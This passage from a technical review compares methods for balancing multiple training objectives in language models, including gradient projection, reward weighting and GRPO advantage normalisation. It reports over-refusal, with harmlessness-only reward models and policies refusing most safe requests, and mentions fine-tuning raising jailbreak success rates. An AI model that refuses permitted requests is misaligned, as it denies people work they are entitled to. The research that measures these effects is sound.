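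*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines between tasks of around 0.1 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.001 for GRPO, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science, logic and code. The paper explains the difference partly by how GRPO weights each response by its *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the average of its group. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any component that all the responses' gradients share cancels out, which doesn't happen in supervised fine-tuning.

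They also prove that the dot product between two tasks' gradients has a smaller upper bound under GRPO. The bound is a product of typical gradient lengths, so it is smaller because GRPO's gradients are short, and it gives no information about the angle between them.

The larger overlap coincided with lower logic accuracy when the tasks were trained one after another. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics alone lowered logic accuracy from 31% to 15%, and fine-tuning on all the tasks in sequence left it at 9%. But fine-tuning on a mixture of the same data improved all four tasks and raised logic accuracy to 34%. This is probably because, in a mixture, an update that harms logic raises the logic loss, and training on logic examples over the next few steps then counteracts the harm. In sequential training, no logic examples remain to correct it. Overlapping gradients therefore did not stop these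 objectives from composing when summed.

### Helpful and harmless reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied helpfulness and harmlessness, the two goals that alignment researchers most often describe as conflicting. They trained single-objective baselines on pairs of responses that people had ranked for either helpfulness or harmlessness, and trained other reward models on a mix of both kinds of pair. They repeated this with six small language models as starting points and three random seeds, which produced 54 reward models. Training on a mixed dataset also minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, in which each goal's weight is its share of the examples.

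On held-out pairs of the kind they had trained on, the helpful-only models averaged 71.2% accuracy, the harmless-only models 71.8% and the mixed models 67.3%. A mixed model that matched both specialists would have scored between them, so mixing lowered accuracy by about four points, on a test where guessing scores 50%. In the SmolLM2 family, the drop shrank with model size, from about six points at 135 million parameters to four at 360 million and one at 1.7 billion. This fits Hu and colleagues' result that a shared layer creates trade-offs when it is too narrow. In the GPT-2 family, however, accuracy dropped more in the largest model than in the smallest, and results varied a lot between seeds.

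Differences on outside benchmarks were much larger. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four of them. XSTest includes both unsafe requests and safe ones that contain alarming words, and the hard set of AlpacaEval compares ordinary helpful answers.

| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests (should refuse) | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests (should refuse) | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
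| XSTest, safe requests (should answer) | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| AlpacaEval, hard set | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |

On dangerous requests, the mixed models score 54 points below the harmless-only ones, but this gap exaggerates the interference between the objectives, because a harmlessness objective on its own does little to discourage refusing everything. The harmless-only models did so well there because they gave refusals the higher score almost everywhere, including on 94% of the safe XSTest requests. Averaged over the two XSTest rows, the mixed models get 75% and the specialists 51% and 52%, so only the mixed models had learned much about which requests to refuse.

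Tanwar and Atanasova also took the comparisons that at least one specialist got right and measured what share the mixed model got right too. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This standard is demanding because the specialists often favour opposite responses, and then one of them must be right.

To look for a cause inside the models, they listed the 10% of *neurons* (individual units in the network) with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Of the neurons on at least one specialist's list, about half were on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Some of this overlap may predate the reward training, because both specialists started from the same pretrained model and the lists rank neurons by activation, not by how much training changed them.

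Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Zeroing neurons that appear on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the mixed models depend heavily on the shared neurons.

Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations from each specialist into the shared neurons of the mixed models. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tests was −0.5, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, and they conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons. I am cautious about this conclusion because there were only eight harmlessness tests and a second set of random neurons scored 0. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, close to no effect.

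Zeroing neurons in the specialists gives similarly mixed evidence. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests, which could mean that these neurons suppress helpfulness. But it also narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad responses. A narrower gap moves accuracy toward chance, and this alone would lower high accuracies and raise low ones.

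### What gradient cosines miss

Each training step estimates the gradients from a small batch of examples, and noise in the estimates can hide a real conflict. Suppose two true gradients have length 1 and a cosine of −0.6, and each estimate adds independent noise of length 10. In a model with billions of parameters the two noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so the measured cosine is about −0.6/101, or −0.006. Its sign may then vary from batch to batch, so neither a cosine near zero nor a conflict ratio near a half rules out conflict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports cosines of about 0.006 between training gradients and the direction back to the model before alignment, even where the two were significantly correlated. Averaging can also hide conflict. *ORPG* (2026), a study of training with several rewards, notes that the average cosine for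 a step can be positive while individual updates within it conflict.

The angle between two gradients also depends on the examples used to compute them. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tested this dependence on models that predict several properties of molecules. When all the tasks used the same molecules, gradient cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured relationships between tasks. The correlation fell steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules. Safety and helpfulness terms usually have different prompts, so a cosine between them partly reflects the difference in prompts. For example, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes the safety gradient only on harmful prompts and the utility gradient on general benchmarks. It compares the two gradients separately for each attention head,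 a component that moves information between positions in the text. In a single cosine for the whole model, conflict in some heads can cancel agreement in others.

The first-order rule also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the two-vector example, the sum $(0.4,0.8)$ improves both terms equally. If recent gradients have been four times as large for the second parameter as for the first, AdamW shrinks the second component of the step by a factor of four relative to the first, giving $(0.4,0.2)$. The dot product with $g_2$ is then −0.08, so $L_2$ gets worse, although neither gradient has changed. Momentum and weight decay alter the step further. Yu and colleagues therefore relate the change in a loss to the dot product of its gradient with the actual change in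 the parameters. Computing each loss on the same batch before and after the step would be more direct.

Cosines can also change quickly. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trained agents to predict both their own actions and the environment's replies. The cosine between the two losses' gradients started at 0.83 and fell to the level of noise within 10 to 20 steps. In *ORPG*'s experiments, conflicts appeared only later in training. Some late conflict is unavoidable when objectives trade off. At the minimum of a weighted sum of two losses, the weighted gradients must cancel, so unless both are zero their cosine is exactly −1. A strongly negative cosine can therefore mean that training has finished. In the example from the first section with $\beta=1$, the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty point in opposite directions when response A reaches its correct probability of 0.73.

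Terms can also interfere when their gradients point the same way. For example, if $L_1=x^2/2$, $x=1$ and the step size is 0.9, one step on $L_1$ alone brings $x$ to 0.1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.005. If a second term adds a gradient that points the same way and is twice as long, the cosine between the two gradients is 1, but the step carries $x$ to −1.7 and raises $L_1$ to 1.445. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared single updates from the same point in training and found only a weak relationship between the cosine and whether an auxiliary task helped or harmed the main one. Harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely, and it depended heavily on the auxiliary task's weight.

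Safety training can suffer in this way too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned aligned models on 100 harmless examples, with no safety term in the loss. In one condition, attacks seeking harmful answers succeeded 83.0% of the time when the examples were chosen at random. Choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety reduced this to 54.2%, but the rate stayed above 52% in every condition, so avoiding conflict did not keep the models safe.

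*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation based on curvature, the way gradients change as the parameters move. For a two-parameter example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is $-x-cxy$, the safety loss is $ky^2/2$, and training starts at $x=y=0$. Fine-tuning at first moves only $x$, which has no effect on safety, and the safety gradient is zero, so the gradients do not conflict. But as $x$ grows, the fine-tuning loss acquires a slope in $y$. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$, $y$ is about $ct^2/2$, and the safety loss is about $kc^2t^4/8$. This is in line with the fourth-power growth that the paper derives for alignment loss under certain geometric conditions. A safety term in the summed loss would begin to push back once $y$ had moved, but a check of the gradients before training would not show that it was needed.

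## Algorithms that rebalance or project gradients

When one term's gradient is much longer than another's and points partly against it, a step on their sum can make the term with the shorter gradient worse. Several algorithms try to prevent this by computing each term's gradient separately and combining the gradients by a rule other than addition. Researchers developed most of these algorithms for networks that perform several tasks at once, often on images, and have since tried them on language models.

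### MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm

Take the gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1.8,2.4)$ from the earlier example, whose cosine is −0.6. A step on their sum raises $L_1$.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri introduced in 2009, considers every weighted average of the gradients, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative, and steps along the shortest one. For two conflicting gradients, the weight on $g_1$ is

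$$\frac{g_2\cdot(g_2-g_1)}{\|g_2-g_1\|^2}=\frac{10.8}{13.6}\approx 0.79,$$

which gives the direction $(0.42,0.49)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.42, so both losses fall, and by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves every term, and MGDA stops. Such a point is called *Pareto stationary*. Every point on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but some Pareto stationary points are not on the front.

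Improving both terms equally is a drawback when one has nearly converged. If $g_1$ shrinks to $(0.01,0)$, MGDA puts 99.8% of the weight on it, and $L_2$ falls at less than a hundred-thousandth of its rate when trained alone. A harmlessness reward already close to its maximum could therefore nearly stop progress on helpfulness.

PCGrad (2020) removes only the conflicting part of each gradient. If $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative, it replaces $g_1$ with its projection onto the plane perpendicular to $g_2$:

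$$g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2=(1,0)+0.2\,(-1.8,2.4)=(0.64,0.48).$$

It then does the same to $g_2$, using the original $g_1$, and gets $(0,2.4)$. The projected sum is $(0.64,2.88)$, which lowers both losses. With two conflicting terms, each loss falls at $1-\cos^2\theta$ times the rate it would fall if trained alone, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original gradients. Here that is 64%, and it doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths. With three or more terms, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. The same kind of projection can protect a model's existing capabilities during new training.

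GradNorm (2018) keeps each term's gradient direction and adjusts the weights so that the terms train at similar speeds. Lu and Jiang give pseudocode for a version that works with GRPO. The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and records each term's initial loss. At each step, it measures the length of each term's weighted gradient and the fraction of the term's initial loss that remains. A term's target length is the average length multiplied by $r^\alpha$, where $r$ is the term's remaining fraction divided by the average remaining fraction. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the gradient lengths closer to their targets, rescales the weights to keep their total the same, and takes a step on the weighted sum.

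If both terms in the example have made equal progress, their target lengths are equal and the weights settle at 1.5 and 0.5. But GradNorm does not guarantee that every term improves. Suppose $L_1$ has fallen to half its initial value and $L_2$ has not moved. With $\alpha=1.5$, the value Lu and Jiang use, the second term's target length is 2.83 times the first's. $L_1$ gets worse when this ratio exceeds 1.67, so GradNorm would undo some of the first term's progress in order to reduce $L_2$ faster.

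| Method | Weights on $g_1$, $g_2$ | Combined gradient | Fall in $L_1$, % of solo rate | Fall in $L_2$, % of solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1, 1 | (−0.8, 2.4) | −80 | 80 |
| PCGrad | 2.8, 1.2 | (0.64, 2.88) | 64 | 64 |
| MGDA | 0.79, 0.21 | (0.42, 0.49) | 42 | 5 |
| GradNorm, equal progress | 1.5, 0.5 | (0.6, 1.2) | 60 | 20 |

The combined gradients differ in length, but changing the learning rate can offset that, so the ratio between the decreases in the two losses matters more than their size. The weights column shows that each method amounts to a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that can change at every step. On this step, PCGrad's projection is equivalent to giving $g_1$ 2.33 times the weight of $g_2$, so a developer who chose that ratio by hand would move the model in the same direction.

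When two conflicting gradients are equally long, PCGrad only lengthens their sum and doesn't change its direction. For $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$ it gives $(0.64,1.28)$, which is the plain sum multiplied by 1.6. Noise can make even this effect smaller. In the earlier example, where noise hid a true cosine of −0.6, the measured cosine was −0.006, so PCGrad would lengthen the step by only 0.6%.

### The case for the plain sum

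Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, argued that researchers had underestimated the plain sum of losses. They compared it with MGDA, PCGrad and several other specialised methods on image classification and reinforcement learning, and gave every method standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping, dropout and penalties on large parameters. No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum. For example, on a task with images of two overlapping handwritten digits, the methods had overlapping confidence intervals across ten runs each.

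Kurin and colleagues also criticise several earlier papers for reporting scores on the validation data, which makes overfitting easier to miss. They instead chose each model on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. But overfitting can't explain why a term gets worse on the training prompts themselves, as a reward can when its covariance with the combined score is negative.

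In a review published the same year and discussed by Kurin and colleagues, Xin and colleagues argued that a sum with well-chosen weights can match the specialised methods. Later experiments support this claim better than the one about equal weights.

*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) tested both claims on harder problems and with newer methods. It scored each model by its average percentage change in performance relative to networks trained on one task each. The table shows results for an equally weighted sum, a sum with other fixed weights, and the best specialised method.

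| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did clearly worse on all three problems, so the earlier defence of the plain sum does not hold in every case. But fixed weights recovered most of the difference, which suggests that the specialised methods help mainly by finding better weights and that changing the weights at every step adds little. The older methods did not find especially good weights. On the digit problem, PCGrad scored −8.2%, barely better than equal weights, and a version of MGDA scored −6.4%. Gama and Grassi did not test GradNorm.

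However, they obtained the fixed weights by first running a specialised method and averaging the weights it used late in training, so finding them this way did not save compute. The procedure was also unreliable on the molecules. Weights from the run with the best learning rate gave scores between about −50% and −95%, and the result in the table uses weights from a run with a lower learning rate.

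When the two tasks were very similar, such as classifying both digits, all the methods performed about equally and most set the weights near 0.5. On street scenes, the methods' results differed only after Gama and Grassi added a third task, and the differences grew when they increased the number of object classes. Shrinking the shared network had little effect, even though Hu and colleagues' theory predicts that a narrow enough shared layer creates trade-offs.

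Gama and Grassi attribute the gaps to interference, which they measure by the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the problems where the methods tied, 0.45 on the harder street-scene problems and 0.3 on the molecules. But this measure depends heavily on the number of tasks. For $m$ unrelated gradients of equal length it is $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Differences in the number of tasks could therefore explain most of the pattern without any increase in conflict.

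### Seven methods on three small language models

Lu and Jiang ran what they describe as the first systematic test of classic scalarization methods on language model alignment. The first version of their paper compares seven existing methods; the count of ten given earlier comes from a later version. Linear weighting uses a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights, and dynamic weighting lets the weights change. The Lagrangian method maximises accuracy and raises the weights on conciseness and clarity while either is below a target of 0.9. The others are Tchebycheff scalarization, GradNorm, MGDA and PAMA, which adapts MGDA's shortest-average idea to language models.

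The mathematics experiment described earlier trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and scoring each response 0 or 1 on each objective. On the two Qwen2.5 models, at least one objective lagged under every method. With GradNorm, the base model's answers soon became short and tidy but less accurate, and the same happened to the instruction-tuned model with the two weighted sums. The Lagrangian method kept the base model's accuracy high but did little for the other two objectives, and PAMA had the same result on the instruction-tuned model.

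The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method, since most of the methods improved all three objectives together on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The training algorithm also mattered. On the Qwen2.5 models, Tchebycheff scalarization kept accuracy fairly high under GRPO but collapsed under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not clip large updates.

Gradient conflict doesn't seem to explain the failures. Lu and Jiang measured the cosines between the three objectives' gradients on each model and found them mostly non-negative and approaching zero as training went on. PCGrad, which they did not test, would therefore have had little to project, though noise may have hidden some conflict. GradNorm had a different problem, because it measures progress by how far each loss has fallen. GRPO's loss depends on how responses compare with others in their group, so it can stay near zero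 however much the responses improve.

### Adjusting the weights by covariance

Lu and Jiang propose their own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), based on their covariance law. CTWA tries to keep every reward's covariance with the combined score above a target. After each update it does the following:

1. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between each reward and the weight that each response received in the update. This response weight is based on the advantage and excludes tokens whose contribution the algorithm clipped.
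2. It averages the covariances over the prompts in the batch and smooths the result over successive steps.
3. If the smoothed covariance $\bar c_m$ for reward $m$ is below its target $c_m^*$, it multiplies that reward's weight by $\exp\!\big(0.05\,(c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big)$. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged.

The target was 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other rewards. If the covariance for accuracy stayed at 0.05, the accuracy weight would grow by 0.5% per step, or 65% over 100 steps. Weights never fall, so a reward loses influence only when another reward gains influence.

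CTWA gave the most balanced results of the eight methods. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base it reached the highest accuracy, with competitive scores for conciseness and clarity. On the two Qwen2.5 models, the Lagrangian method ended with slightly higher accuracy than CTWA but did worse on conciseness and clarity.

This comparison does not show that CTWA beats a well-tuned plain sum. The fixed sum gave each reward a weight of about one third, while CTWA's higher target for accuracy made it favour the hardest objective. CTWA's accuracy weight grew much faster than the others, so a useful next test would be a fixed sum that gives accuracy a similarly large share. CTWA may also treat a finished objective as a failing one. If every response to a prompt is clear, the clarity reward doesn't vary, so its covariance is zero and CTWA would raise the weight on clarity.

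### Why the result might depend on the model

Lu and Jiang's explanation for the difference between the models rests on the lower bound on the gradient mentioned earlier, which takes the form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For an average combined score $V$ with maximum $V^*$, the condition is

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,(V^*-V)$$

for some positive $\mu$, and it rules out a stall at a poor compromise. They derive this value for $\mu$:

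$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\right).$$

Here $p^*$ is the current probability of the best response, $s^*$ is its combined score and $B$ is a bound on the size of any score. The quantity $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most the network's logits (its raw next-token scores) can change per unit of a small parameter change. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly the best response's own gradient moves the model towards that response.

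The derivation makes three assumptions:

- One response has the highest score, by some minimum margin.
- Unless the policy is already optimal, it gives no token a probability above $1-\epsilon$.
- The gradients from the different tokens of a response all point in broadly similar directions, with cosines of at least some positive $c$.

On this account, a model is prone to interference if it rarely produces the best response, if that response's combined score is barely higher than the others', or if the gradients from its tokens mostly cancel.

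But $\mu$ can never be positive under these assumptions. By the second assumption, a response of $L$ tokens has a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, so its odds $p^*/(1-p^*)$ are at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. For a realistic vocabulary, $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\max}$, and $s^*$ is at most $B$. The first part of the bracket is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{L}$, which is always less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. So the theorem never rules out a stall, for Qwen3 or any other model.

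The explanation is still plausible, since a training run learns only from the responses it samples. Researchers could test it directly by sampling many answers from each model before training and counting how many satisfy all three rewards.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, adapted MGDA to train a language model to be helpful and harmless. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ and then finds the shortest weighted average, as MGDA does. With $p=1$, both gradients have length 1, so the shortest average of the two weights them equally. In the running example, this produces $(0.2,0.4)$, which lowers $L_1$ by 0.2 and $L_2$ by 0.6 per unit of step size, in proportion to the gradients' original lengths. With $p=2$ and two conflicting terms, GAPO's direction is the same as PCGrad's.

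Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and scored it with the same reward models they used in training. The table gives the results on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and safety. Higher scores are better, and the last column is the share of responses the harmlessness model rated as safe.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Safe responses, % |
|---|---|---|---|
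| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| Weighted sum with adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

The model trained only on harmlessness scored so well on safety because it refused to answer most prompts. Li and colleagues also rank models by the average of the two scores, and this model averages 2.92, compared with 2.06 for the model before reinforcement learning. A model that refuses almost everything can therefore count as an improvement when models are ranked by average reward score.

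Safe RLHF barely changed the harmlessness score. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already nearly met the method's limit on harm, so the weight on harmlessness soon fell. The developer sets this limit, and a stricter one might have led to a different result.

GAPO beat MGDA on both scores, but the table does not include a sum with fixed weights. Li and colleagues compare the fixed-weight sum only with P-GAPO, a variant that scales each gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by a weight the user chooses. They trained models with both methods at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better in most cases at 0.4 and 0.6, and the fixed-weight sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The same weight also has a different effect in each method, because only P-GAPO removes the effect of gradient length. With only four settings each, it's hard to tell how much of P-GAPO's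 lead would remain after a finer search over fixed weights.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with a weighted sum. Its method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The user chooses the weights. RACO computes the ordinary weighted gradient $g_0$, then adds a correction $c$ times as long as $g_0$ to help the objective that would otherwise improve least.

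In the running example, weights of one half give $g_0=(-0.4,1.2)$, which would make the first term worse. With $c=0.4$, the correction is $(0.51,0)$ and the total is $(0.11,1.2)$, so both terms improve.

The correction comes from an earlier method, CAGrad, which can give a large share to a term that the user weights lightly. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two directly opposed objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad builds its correction from a mixture of the two gradients, and in this case the first gradient's share is 0.69. RACO caps each share at the user's weight, so the first falls to 0.05. After 100 steps, the weighted loss was 0.27 with CAGrad, 0.22 with RACO and 0.20 with plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent did best on this measure because it minimises the weighted loss directly.

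Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem shows that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the same weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. RACO therefore has the same objective as the plain sum, though in a large network it may reach a different critical point or strike a better balance within a limited number of steps. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

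The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each with about four billion parameters, trained at five settings of the objective weights. RACO generally reached a better trade-off than either the weighted sum or AMoPO, a method that adapts the weights during training. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless than those trained with the other methods but much more helpful.

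They also asked GPT-5.1 to choose between responses, giving priority to harmlessness. With helpfulness weights of 0.5 and 0.8, RACO's win rates in the sixteen comparisons with the two baselines ranged from 47.0% to 76.5%. These percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the size of the harmlessness test that Li and colleagues took from the Safe RLHF study. With 83 prompts, a win rate between about 39% and 61% is compatible with two equally good models, and only six of the sixteen win rates were above that range.

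### Cost compared with tuning the weights

RACO's experiments give the best evidence that changing the gradients can beat a tuned sum of language model objectives, because they compare the two across a range of weights. The tuning was uneven, though, because Chen and colleagues chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted sum had no such setting and used mostly default training options. A fairer test would use the same amount of computation for each method, including a search over learning rates and more weights for the weighted sum. Neither GAPO nor CTWA has shown a clear gain over a sum tuned in this way, and in Gama and Grassi's experiments well-chosen fixed weights came within about one percentage point of the best specialised method.

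These methods need extra time and memory mostly because they compute the gradients separately. Kurin and colleagues point out that a plain sum needs one backward pass through the network per step, however many terms it has, because it uses only the gradient of the sum. MGDA and PCGrad normally need one pass per term and must store each gradient, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of terms. For a model with seven billion parameters, each stored gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. In reinforcement learning, the total time grows more slowly because all the terms can share the same sampled responses.

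Li and colleagues reduce memory use by choosing the weights from the gradients of the last layer only. The guarantee that every term improves then holds only for that layer, so a step could still make a term worse by changing the other layers. RACO needs a gradient for each objective, and Chen and colleagues give no running times. CTWA doesn't need these separate gradients, since it uses only rewards and advantages that the training run has already computed.

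Each new choice of weights for a plain sum requires another training run. With two terms, five values of the weight ratio are enough for a rough search, but five terms have four independent ratios, and a grid of five values for each would take 625 runs. Specialised methods are therefore most attractive when there are many terms, even if they only find weights that a long enough search would also have found.

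## Reward weights and normalisation

Developers set fixed weights to control how much each reward counts relative to the others. GRPO converts the weighted sum into advantages, and this step can change how much each reward counts from one prompt to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

### What GRPO does to a summed reward

For each response in a group, GRPO adds up the weighted rewards to get a total $s_i$. The advantage of response $i$ is

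$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and only two responses. If the responses' totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, which gives the same advantages, as do totals of 1 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this reward collapse in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA. They argue that when one response earns neither reward, the other should produce a stronger update if it earns both rewards than if it earns only one.

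With more responses, GRPO keeps the relative gaps within a group. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1, 0 and 1. It still discards the absolute size of the gaps, so a prompt whose responses differ by 0.1 has as much influence as one whose responses differ by 2.

Summing the rewards causes another kind of collapse. In *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same total reward, even if their individual rewards differ. This follows from using a weighted sum. A developer who gives accuracy and brevity equal weights is treating a long correct answer and a short wrong one as equally good. If the developer does not want that, the problem is in the objective rather than the normalisation.

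### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}.$$

A reward that is the same for every response in the group contributes nothing. GDPO then normalises the results across the whole batch of prompts, so that the advantages do not grow as developers add rewards. Before this last step, totals of 0 and 1 in the two-response example still give advantages of ±0.707, but totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.414.

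GDPO separates fewer cases than Liu and colleagues suggest. They give an example with three responses, in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. GRPO assigns zero advantage to all three. They state that GDPO does not, but with equal weights it does. GDPO normalises the first reward to (0.577, 0.577, −1.155) and the second to exactly the negative of that, so the two cancel. They cancel because the two rewards have the same standard deviation. When the standard deviations differ, GDPO can give different advantages to responses with the same total.

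Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation also changes the effective weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect optimises a weighted sum in which reward $k$ has weight $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is its standard deviation on that prompt. Each unit of a reward therefore counts for more when that reward varies less.

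For example, suppose accuracy and length have equal weights, and in a group of 16 responses, eight are correct and 15 are within the length limit. The standard deviations are 0.516 for accuracy and 0.25 for length, so normalisation roughly doubles the weight of length relative to accuracy. If the one response over the limit is correct, the advantages are as follows.

| Response | Number | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
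|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong and short | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Correct and long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO penalises the long correct answer and the short wrong ones equally, as equal weights imply. GDPO penalises the long correct answer nearly four times as much as the short wrong ones. GDPO gives the length reward more weight as the group grows, because a single violation among $G$ responses has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt G$. The weight of length relative to correctness would increase by a factor of four with 64 responses, but only 1.15 with four.

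Whether this is a distortion depends on what the weights are for. Under GRPO, all the rewards share one denominator, so on any given prompt a reward with weight 0.5 counts half as much per unit as one with weight 1. Under GDPO, it counts half as much per standard deviation. GRPO suits rewards with meaningful units, such as the share of correct answers. GDPO is more useful when the rewards come from learned models with arbitrary scales, since a model that gives scores from 0 to 100 would otherwise outweigh one that gives scores from 0 to 1.

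A small standard deviation also makes the remaining differences more likely to be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. All else being equal, the bound is 25 times as high at a variance of 0.01 as at 0.25. GRPO has this problem when the total reward barely differs between responses, while GDPO has it whenever any single reward barely differs.

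### Correlated rewards

The variance of a sum of two rewards is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. When responses that do well on one reward tend to do badly on the other, the covariance is negative, which shrinks GRPO's denominator, the standard deviation of the summed reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 0.5, the denominator is 0.95 if their correlation is 0.8, 0.71 if it is zero and 0.32 if it is −0.8. A response whose total is 0.3 above the group's average therefore gets an advantage of 0.32, 0.42 or 0.95 respectively.

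Researchers disagree about whether this is useful. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, regard it as a helpful adjustment of the update's strength. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, regard it as a fault, because a denominator close to zero turns noise into large advantages. Both can be right, depending on the rewards. Suppose eight of 16 responses are correct but long, seven are short but wrong, and one is correct and short. The last has a total reward of 2 and the others have 1, so the response a developer would most want to reinforce gets an advantage of 3.75. But if all 16 totals were 1 and a reward model's random error raised one of them to 1.01, that response would also get 3.75.

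CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so that rewards on a large scale do not dominate the denominator. This scales all of a prompt's advantages by the same factor, so it changes only how much the prompt influences the update. In tests with seven rewards for writing code, CorrGRPO's average pass rate over four benchmarks was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than GDPO's at each of four model sizes. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, CorrGRPO left one of the rewarded measures, the share of programs that ran without errors, at 80.7%, while GRPO raised it to 85.5%.

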